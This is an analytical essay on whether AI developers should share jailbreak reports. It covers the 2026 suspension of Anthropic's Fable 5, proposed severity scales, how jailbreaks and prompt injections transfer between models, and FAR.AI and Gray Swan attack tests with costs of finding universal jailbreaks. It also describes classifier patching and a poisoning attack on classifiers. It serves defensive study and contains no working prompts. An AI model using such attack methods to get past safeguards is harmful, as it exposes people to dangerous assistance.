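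After word of Amazon's discovery reached the US government, Anthropic received an order on June 12 under export control law to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, attributes the decision to reported warnings about the discovery. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. No government had used these powers against an AI model before. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

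The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration described it as the work of a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic replied the same day that the order contained no details, that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It warned that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

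Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had given attackers something new. It reported on June 30 that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even the small and cheap Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak was minor, because an attacker could have done as well with other models. This is fairly strong evidence, although Anthropic had the most to gain from the result and its first statement had not mentioned any exploit code. CNAS had still considered the severity unresolved on June 26.

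Anthropic spent the two weeks after the order reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the public regained access the next day with the new classifier in place, which raises more false alarms than before.

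All this would discourage a company from telling its rivals about weaknesses in its own model. A jailbreak that the model's developer considered trivial kept a flagship product from every customer for almost three weeks. Each additional company that knows about a jailbreak might take it to the government, for good reasons or bad. The Forum's rules offer limited protection. Passing information to a government is not among the nine permitted uses, but the rules cover what members receive from each other, and Amazon had found this jailbreak itself.

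Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith. It offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the suspension presumably cost it business too, and it helped with the review afterwards. But a less friendly competitor will have noticed how much damage a report can do.

Reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic has become easier. Its open HackerOne programme dates from the suspension, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the change, since the company's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks, where the harm could be at least as bad, remains closed. Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. It did not promise to notify its rivals, though they may have the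 same weakness.

### Scoring how severe a jailbreak is

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the company and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has since proposed one, and so has CNAS. The two proposals overlap a good deal.

| What the score measures | Anthropic and partners | CNAS |
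|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do that they could not do before | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of harmful request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | |
| How easily people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it survives long conversations and tasks | | Depth |

Anthropic's draft adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is assigned level 0, whatever its other scores. The draft gives the example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, when no other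 tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

Amazon's finding would probably also have scored zero under that rule. Conveniently for Anthropic, the scale gives a lot of weight to the point its own defence relied on. Still, the rule makes sense if the aim is to reduce total misuse.

Scoring jailbreaks by capability gain complicates sharing because the gain depends on the model. A jailbreak that is critical on the most capable model could score zero on a weaker one, so recipients will have to test it themselves rather than adopt the sender's score. Neither proposal scores the number of developers affected, which someone deciding whether to share most needs to know, though 0DIN's scheme does. CNAS would get the same information by having two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce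 each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

The Forum now has its own proposal for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the proposal rates them by what they let an attacker do, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws. That sounds close to Anthropic's draft, but a Forum scale has the advantage that members already have a channel for using it.

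A common scale won't settle every dispute if each company still grades the jailbreaks found in its own models. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood expert testing, which gives them a reason to underrate reported jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

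### Whether sharing could do more harm than good

The fifth premise is that sharing does not cause more misuse than it prevents. Leaks, lost effort and false alarms could each make it false. Liability, antitrust law and concern for reputation discourage companies from sharing, which leaves misuse roughly unchanged. These three factors are therefore better explanations for why companies share so little than evidence that sharing is harmful.

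Neither of the Forum's 2026 updates mentions a leak, but they report so little that this isn't very reassuring. What matters is how a leak compares with the chance that attackers would have found the jailbreak anyway. Sharing reduces misuse if

chance attackers find it anyway × share of harm that patches prevent > chance of a leak × share of harm done before the patches arrive

where both shares refer to the harm the jailbreak would do on the other developers' models if attackers had it and nobody there patched.

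As an invented example, say attackers have a 20% chance of finding a jailbreak on their own, patches would prevent half the harm, and a leak would allow a fifth of the harm before the patches were ready. Sharing is then worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 50%. If the patches prevented only a tenth of the harm and came too late to reduce the harm from a leak, the threshold would fall to 2%. Sharing with companies that patch slowly or badly is therefore much riskier than sharing with competent ones.

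The threshold is also low for jailbreaks that attackers are unlikely to discover. If attackers have a 1% chance of discovering a jailbreak and the recipients patch well, sharing is worthwhile only when the chance of a leak is below 2.5%. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, sharing with the five other members of the Forum carries about a 5% chance of a leak, which is above the threshold. The chance would be about 10% if the Forum took in all twelve companies on METR's list. If a jailbreak is already on a public forum, developers might as well send it to everyone, because a leak would reveal nothing new.

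An embargo controls when a researcher publishes, but it doesn't stop an employee or an intruder from taking a copy. For the rare jailbreaks that only an expert team could find, it is safer to share the defence and withhold the prompt. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for safeguards consists entirely of defences that developers already run. A general standard like this strengthens the weakest safeguards but may miss a new technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more targeted version, in which a clearinghouse would securely host shared datasets for training classifiers. Holding the datasets in one place would make the clearinghouse an attractive target, so it would need very good security.

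Free riding is harder to assess, because nobody has measured whether developers search less once their rivals send them jailbreaks. They still have strong reasons to do their own searching. A company whose model fails in public bears most of the embarrassment, and since June 2026 it also risks having the government suspend the model. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, which was before that suspension but more than a year after the Forum's agreement took effect. One company's decision doesn't prove much, but if Anthropic had been free riding, we would expect it to have cut that work rather than expanded it.

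Fear of liability can deter a company from receiving reports as well as from sending them. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer that documents its model's risks may be creating evidence for people who later sue it for negligence. A report from a rival is especially risky because it proves when the recipient knew about the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this helps explain why companies leave reports unanswered, although an overworked safety team would also leave them unanswered. Fear of liability can also push a company to act, because ignoring a report would make it look worse.

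The Frontier Model Forum tries to limit the legal risk by keeping its channel separate from official reporting. It told a government workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reports, and it advises against any design in which sharing automatically triggers a duty to report. This separation probably makes members more candid with each other, but it also means regulators learn less. A clearinghouse that notified governments immediately might receive fewer reports from developers than the Forum does.

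Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, is another reason for caution. Companies that jointly decide what their products will refuse to do could appear to be agreeing to limit what they sell. The Forum has built legal protections against this, but evidently some doubt remains. In June 2026, more than a year after the members signed, its executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole also asked when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to the government. Export controls could complicate the Forum's expansion because several obvious candidates are foreign, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

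Developers may hold back to protect their reputations, because telling a competitor about a universal jailbreak in their own model means admitting that its safeguards failed. A clearinghouse could reduce this problem by notifying everyone affected at once, so that no company would have to tell its rivals itself. Sharing a defence without explaining what led to it would also help. But staying silent can damage a company's reputation too, since frustrated researchers sometimes publish their findings. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that researchers would have no recourse if they signed and the company rejected their submission, and no responsible way to report if they didn't sign.

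False alarms get less attention than leaks, although they have already happened with Fable 5. Each patch may block some harmless requests, so with sharing, a developer's customers may have harmless requests blocked because of jailbreaks found on another developer's model. If a developer patches a hundred reported jailbreaks and each patch blocks a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together the patches block about 10% of them. In cybersecurity, this could even increase misuse, because many of the people the classifiers block are looking for flaws to fix.

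Recipients could avoid much of this by patching only the jailbreaks that matter, which is why both the Forum and Meserole want members to share fewer, more useful reports. But a cautious legal department, worried about liability, will want to patch every jailbreak reported to it. An agreed severity scale would help, because a developer that left a level 0 jailbreak unpatched could show that it had followed the industry's standard.

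## Whether a jailbreak found on one model works on others

A jailbreak found on one model transfers if it also works on another. The first premise of the case for sharing is that jailbreaks often transfer.

Researchers have known since 2023 that jailbreaks can transfer between models. That year, Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of nonsense text that made the models answer harmful requests, and the same strings worked on commercial models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) puts the success rates at over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and the first Claude. Those models are now obsolete, and developers have put more safeguards around their successors.

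### Why jailbreaks transfer, and why they sometimes don't

Developers train their models on much the same public text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so the models may have similar weaknesses. A jailbreak that exploits a weakness common to most models has a good chance of working on all of them. In tests of one automated attack, *ICON* (2026) found that prompts that had jailbroken Claude 4.5 worked unchanged 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4.

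But developers also choose different training examples and build different classifiers. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attack that worked on DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than half the time but failed badly on more cautious model families. Transfer can also fail when the models are very different in size. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a small open-weight model to design images meant to make other models comply. With these images, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers rose only from 24% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%.

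*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, defines the transfer ratio as a jailbreak's success rate on a second model divided by its success rate on the first. A jailbreak that works 80% of the time on one model and 20% of the time on another has a ratio of 0.25. The review also proposes an index of how concentrated a jailbreak's success is across models, calculated by squaring each model's share of the total success and adding the squares. With four models, the index is 0.25 if the jailbreak works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one.

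A low index means there are many developers to warn. But the ratio and index aren't enough to decide whether a warning is worthwhile, because both are the same whether a jailbreak works 2% or 90% of the time on every model. A developer receiving a warning mainly needs to know how often the jailbreak works on its own model.

### What predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and compared every pair of models. They found that a jailbreak's strength on one model and how similarly the two models represent ordinary text internally both helped predict whether it would work on the other. They measured strength by how harmful and helpful the first model's answers were, averaged over ten tries.

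To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other when the overlap was high, but only sometimes when it was low.

One experiment suggests that jailbreaks transfer between models because the models are similar internally. Researchers trained three models, each to imitate a model from a different family, using only that model's answers to harmless requests. The imitators became more similar internally to the originals, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitators became more likely to work on the originals. Because the training included no responses to harmful requests, the imitators could not have picked up the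 weakness by copying the originals' refusals.

Companies train models on their rivals' answers, as in Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude's abilities. If imitation on that scale also makes jailbreaks for the copy more likely to work on the original, Anthropic would have reason to want reports from Alibaba, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum. Nobody has published a test of this on models of that size.

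For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues generated 10,000 nonsense strings like those from 2023 for each of four small open-weight models, and examined how the strings affected the models' internal activations. Earlier research had found that a model's activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests, and that shifting them along this "refusal direction" can turn refusals on or off. The strings that worked on many requests were mainly those that pushed the activations furthest from refusal.

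The same string was about as likely to work on two requests with different meanings as on two with similar meanings. A developer that hears of a jailbreak for questions about explosives should therefore also test it on questions about malware.

A simpler predictor is how a model answers questions. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers. Models that gave similar answers tended to be about equally easy to jailbreak, and a handful of test questions predicted this better than knowing which company had made the model. Even answers to harmless questions helped with the prediction. The method predicts how easily a model can be jailbroken overall, not whether a particular jailbreak will work on it, but a clearinghouse could still use such a test to decide whom to warn first.

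### Transfer from well-defended models to weaker ones

The best evidence on which way attacks transfer between models comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Competitors attempted prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page to hijack another person's AI agent. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the attacker is not the user, but both get a model to do something its training should prevent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

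Attacks transferred much more often from Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, than to it. Of the 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5, and attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on it only 1% to 5% of the time.

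Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a well-defended model requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while cruder tricks are enough for a poorly defended one. Another possible explanation is that contestants, who could switch between models, developed some attacks on several weak models before trying them on Opus. Those attacks would already work on the weak models. The researchers acknowledge that adapting attacks this way may have inflated the transfer rates.

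This can't be the whole explanation, because automated jailbreaks developed on a single model show the same pattern. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that jailbreaks developed on a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) worked 92% of the time on one with 8 billion. Jailbreaks from smaller models did much worse on a model with 120 billion. Ball and colleagues found that nonsense strings transferred more often from the better-defended of two small models to the other than in the opposite direction. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that an automated attacker developed on better-defended models also did better on other models.

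In the competition, a model's developer and training seemed to affect how well it resisted attacks more than its capability did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

### FAR.AI's test of four hosted models

In July 2026 FAR.AI tried the same attacks on the leading models of four companies: Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks, each combining several of their 67 components. They chose the components at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced jailbreaker assembled the other 500 without tailoring them to any one model.

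The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests with little innocent use, and the other half plainly stated a harmful purpose. The team first sent the models each request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each did for one request, and Grok did for 15.

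Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
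|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. Because there were only 500 expert-guided attacks, at least 116 must have been universal jailbreaks on both Grok and Gemini. That is half of those that worked on Gemini, although an attack might have worked in different domains on the two models. None was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test could not show whether universal jailbreaks for those two models would also work on Grok and Gemini.

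The team calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the successful attacks were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries attacks one at a time, screens each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first reliable one. In the four domains other than biology, the estimated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

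The choice of method greatly changes some figures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24 using the simple average, while the estimate for the one-at-a-time attacker is $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

No attack succeeded on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the team could not calculate a cost per success directly. It instead used a statistical rule of thumb that if none of *n* random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in *n* would. It calculated that searching for an attack that rare would cost about $14,200. The true cost of a random search could be much higher. An attacker with a better method might pay less, and one without FAR.AI's toolkit would have to build something similar first.

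The team used an AI model to grade the answers. An answer counted as harmful only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the dangerous details on a prepared list. To check the grader, staff labelled 600 answers and rechecked every disagreement. The grader matched their labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

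The grader missed a third of the successful attempts in biology. If it had missed that share for every jailbreak, even one that worked on all 72 biological requests would have scored about 67%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The errors can't have been that uniform, since the grader recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. But the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are less likely to be grading errors, because staff checked 200 randomly chosen answers from those companies' earlier models and found no successful jailbreaks.

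The test left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly change a prompt in response to what the model does. These attacks take more effort but can be especially effective against well-defended models. The test shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist low-effort attacks that work on Grok and Gemini. It does not show that they are secure, since Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it tried.

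More recent tests also find differences between developers' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 49 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one.

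### Bare models and deployed systems

Most studies of what predicts transfer used open-weight models without the classifiers and monitoring that could stop the same jailbreak on a deployed system. *JailBound* (2026) tested prompts developed on an open-weight Qwen model and found that they transferred least often to Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, more often to Gemini, and most often to several open-weight models. It could not determine how much of the difference came from the models' training and how much from the safeguards around them.

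FAR.AI first sent each system harmful requests without jailbreaks and recorded how often it blocked them before the model started to answer. The table compares that rate with the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying jailbreaks one at a time.

| Domain | Gemini: requests blocked | Gemini: cost of a jailbreak | Grok: requests blocked | Grok: cost of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
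| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology was the only domain in which Google and SpaceXAI blocked most requests in advance, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreaks on their models. Without that blocking, the same models would probably have been vulnerable in biology too. The grader's misses may account for part of the difference, but they were also common in explosives, where random search did find universal jailbreaks.

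Blocking some requests in advance is not enough, since Grok blocked 39% of the chemical requests and was still the cheapest model to break in that domain. It is also not always necessary, since GPT-5.6 Sol blocked hardly any chemical requests in advance but yielded no universal chemical jailbreak. Its refusal training or a later safeguard must have stopped the attacks. Fable 5 blocked every request in all five domains.

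Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because they think the weaknesses that make jailbreaks transfer lie deep in how models represent text. Classifiers can share weaknesses too. *STACK* (2025) showed that an attack developed against one set of classifiers could get past another set.

A jailbreak report should identify which safeguards the jailbreak got past. A developer with a good input classifier may have nothing to fix if the jailbreak worked only on a model without one, but should worry if it also got past another developer's classifiers. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which introduces an index of model safety, already separates requests blocked by the surrounding system from those the model itself refused. Jailbreak reports could make the same distinction.

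### Who gains most from a report

A report is most useful to a developer whose model has the weakness and whose system lacks a defence against it. The evidence suggests that Google or SpaceXAI would often be in this position when receiving a report from Anthropic, and that Anthropic would be in it much less often when receiving one from them. The best-defended developers may therefore provide more useful reports than they receive. They would also bear the risks of sharing and help competitors that had spent less on safeguards.

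Developers of well-defended models would still gain something from sharing, because the few outside attacks that work on their models reveal weaknesses that their own testers may have missed. Anthropic and OpenAI could also learn from each other. But a developer with a well-defended model will notice that it would receive less than it gives, and may reasonably ask what the others are contributing.

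Gray Swan's handling of its competition data shows what developers miss when rivals don't share jailbreaks. It gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full set only to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Anthropic's rivals therefore would not have received the 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, although at least 44% of them worked on every other model. Gray Swan did publish 95 attacks on Qwen after checking that none worked on any closed model, a sensible precaution that other researchers could copy.

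The earlier illustration with four developers assumed that a jailbreak works 80% of the time on an unpatched rival model, which is near the top of the range for attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5. If it worked 60% of the time, patching all four models instead of only the finder's would cut copiers' success rate from 50% to 14.5%, a drop of about 36 percentage points compared with 50 in the earlier illustration. Persistent offenders' success rate would fall from 97% to 67%, nearly as large a drop as before, because someone who tries three unpatched models is still likely to succeed on at least one. If a jailbreak came from a weak model and worked only 2% of the time on the others, warning their developers would make almost no difference.

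A developer that receives a jailbreak report can also be too poorly defended to benefit much. When hundreds of composed attacks work on its model, blocking one leaves attackers with plenty of others, and the developer needs better safeguards more than another report. It also has to act on what it already knows. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have found that jailbreak online without a rival's help.

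## Turning a report into protection

A jailbreak report protects nobody until the developer that receives it changes its safeguards. The second premise of the case for sharing is that recipients can do this well and quickly enough. A good patch blocks most variants of the jailbreak. It must also avoid interfering with honest users, or the developer will soon want to weaken it.

### The steps from report to patch

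Developers usually patch a jailbreak by retraining a classifier rather than the model it protects. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, and that its refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can retrain a classifier in under an hour.

The recipient first tries to reproduce the jailbreak on its own model with all safeguards running. The jailbreak may not transfer, in which case there is nothing to patch. If it does, the recipient tries it on other harmful requests to learn whether it is narrow or universal, then decides how urgent the problem is. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists what the company considers at this point: whether the jailbreak is public, how capable the model remains when jailbroken, what a fix would cost, and how the fix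 would affect legitimate users.

Next the developer needs more examples, because one prompt shows only one wording. It has a language model write hundreds of prompts in the same style that make different harmful requests, which researchers call jailbreak proliferation. It then mixes these variants with harmless prompts and retrains the classifier to tell them apart. Making the classifier stricter instead is quicker but blocks more legitimate users.

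Before releasing the new classifier, the developer tests it on jailbreak variants left out of its training data and on ordinary harmless requests. If it flags too many harmless requests, the developer can add harmless examples that resemble the jailbreak and retrain it. The developer then installs the classifier everywhere it offers the model, including through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and an hour or two to evaluate it, but deploying it sometimes took days longer.

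All this assumes the recipient already has a classifier for the right subject. Google and SpaceXAI blocked none of FAR.AI's plain cyber or explosives requests in advance, so either company might have to build a classifier before it could retrain one. The developers that would gain most from a report may therefore be the slowest to use it. Google screens biological requests thoroughly, which suggests that it knows how to build such a defence but has not extended it to other subjects.

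### Blocking the wording or the technique

A patch that blocks only the exact prompt fails once somebody rewords it. A classifier trained on several hundred rewordings can learn what they have in common, so it can also block new ones. In FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched well-known prompts, so they rebuilt them around the same mechanisms. They didn't measure how much better the rebuilt versions worked, but they found many universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini made largely from recycled public ideas. Whatever SpaceXAI and Google had done about the published prompts, they had not removed the underlying weaknesses.

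### Rapid Response

The idea of patching a whole technique from a few examples comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They took six published jailbreak techniques and altered each one to imitate an attacker who modifies a jailbreak after a developer has patched it. They then trained five kinds of defence on a few successful examples of the original attacks, and tested them on new attacks of the original kind and on the altered versions. The models behind the defences were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all now long out of date.

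The best defence was a retrained input classifier. Given one example of each attack, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on the altered versions. If half of the altered attacks had worked before the retraining, about 3% would have worked afterwards.

Another defence used a language model to write filters that matched specific text patterns. Given one example of each attack, these filters cut the success of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attacks were altered. This is fairly direct evidence that matching a jailbreak's text protects less than learning its technique.

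Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated many times, 12% of attacks of the original and altered kinds still succeeded. That fell to 1.3% when they used up to 1,000 generated variants of each attack. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less.

A company that can generate variants may therefore need only one good example of each technique, so a sender can withhold the rest of its collection. The withheld prompts would still be useful for testing, because a recipient that trains and tests on its own variants will probably overestimate its coverage. The sender or a clearinghouse could run its own variants against the patched model and return only the score, which would show the recipient its coverage without disclosing the prompts.

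The experiment was easier than real life in two ways. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards and learn from them. They also didn't test the patched classifier against people who knew how it worked and were trying to beat it, which they left for future research.

Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking one of its classifiers. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment provided, because people wrote the later attacks over time instead of following a fixed recipe. But the testers were not attacking the patched classifier, and if the same people wrote prompts in both halves, the later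 prompts may have resembled the earlier ones.

Even at a 0.53% success rate, a persistent user would eventually get a harmful answer. But getting dozens of answers would take thousands of attempts, which would be easier for the developer to notice.

The Anthropic result supports sharing large, dated collections of attacks, such as the jailbreak repositories that members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged. But recipients should check their contents. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that tampering with 1% of the training examples could, in the worst cases, make such a classifier block nearly everything or miss nearly every attack. A clearinghouse that accepted prompts from anyone would need to verify them before passing them on.

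### How patches age

A classifier that works today may fail as attackers change their prompts. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreak prompts.

The votes don't show who used which prompt on which day, so the researchers simulated users. Simulated novices picked jailbreaks in proportion to their total votes, on the theory that beginners find whatever is best known. Simulated experienced users picked them in proportion to how fast their votes were rising, because experienced users follow what is new. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, choosing between the two rules with equal probability each time. Both kinds of simulated user only copy existing jailbreaks.

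A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week. Each week's detector labelled that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct. With false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the detector that never changed caught 95.8%. Having people label every prompt would have produced the same result but cost far more.

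This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector could still recognise nearly all of the next week's prompts, so it rarely introduced errors into the training of the next detector. When the researchers tested two automated attack methods absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that drew harmful answers.

The researchers built a separate system for unfamiliar attacks that checks what a prompt does instead of what it looks like. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others on different subjects and counts how many kinds of harm the model then helps with. If the model helps with at least five, the system treats the prompt as a universal jailbreak. The system caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two new methods. It also raised false alarms on 1% of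 harmless requests, which is too many for automatic retraining but acceptable if human analysts review the results. A developer that has received a report could run a similar test to see whether the jailbreak is universal on its own model.

These results suggest that a developer that retrains regularly can keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks by watching its own users, so hearing about reworded jailbreaks from competitors would add little. It is much more likely to miss a technique unlike anything in its training data, and one early example from a competitor could spare it from learning about the technique through misuse.

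The study probably makes keeping up with new jailbreaks look easier than it is, because the researchers assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. They also used only single prompts that people had posted publicly in 2023. Neither condition fits an expert team, so the figures mainly apply to people who copy published jailbreaks.

### Borrowing another developer's defence

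A recipient might save time by installing a defence that another developer has already built. In the May 2026 study that compared 82 models by how they answer questions, Helm and colleagues tested whether a defence chosen for one model would help a similar one. The defence placed one example of an attack, followed by a refusal, in front of every user's prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers picked the one of 220 such examples that best reduced the success of a sample of attacks.

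The researchers then moved these defences to other models. A defence from the model with the most similar answers cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 points for one from a model by the same company. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no common refusal phrase. When an AI model judged the answers instead, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the advantage of choosing by similarity nearly disappeared.

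The study also found that choosing defences for three representative models, and giving every other model the defence of the representative nearest to it, achieved 93% to 99% of the benefit of choosing them for all 23. A clearinghouse could in principle choose defences for a few representative models and let each developer use the one for the model closest to its own.

This defence made the models more cautious about everything. The share of 100 harmless requests that they answered fell from 73% to 41% by the refusal-phrase measure, and from 68% to 47% according to the AI judge. On attacks that the researchers had not used to choose the defence, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones. Developers could make a model more reluctant to answer in general without sharing anything, so transferring that reluctance from one model to another achieves little.

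Classifiers may be easier to share. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the same input classifier screened prompts for models from three companies, and the strong results are averages over all three. Training data for such a classifier should therefore be useful to developers with very different models. But nobody has published a test in which one company's classifier data protected a competitor's deployed system.

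### The Fable 5 patch and the cost of false alarms

Anthropic's response to Amazon's June 2026 report, which led to the suspension of Fable 5, is the best-documented patch prompted by another company's finding. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic expected the remaining answers to contain too little detail to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the safeguards before and after the change and judged both versions extremely strong.

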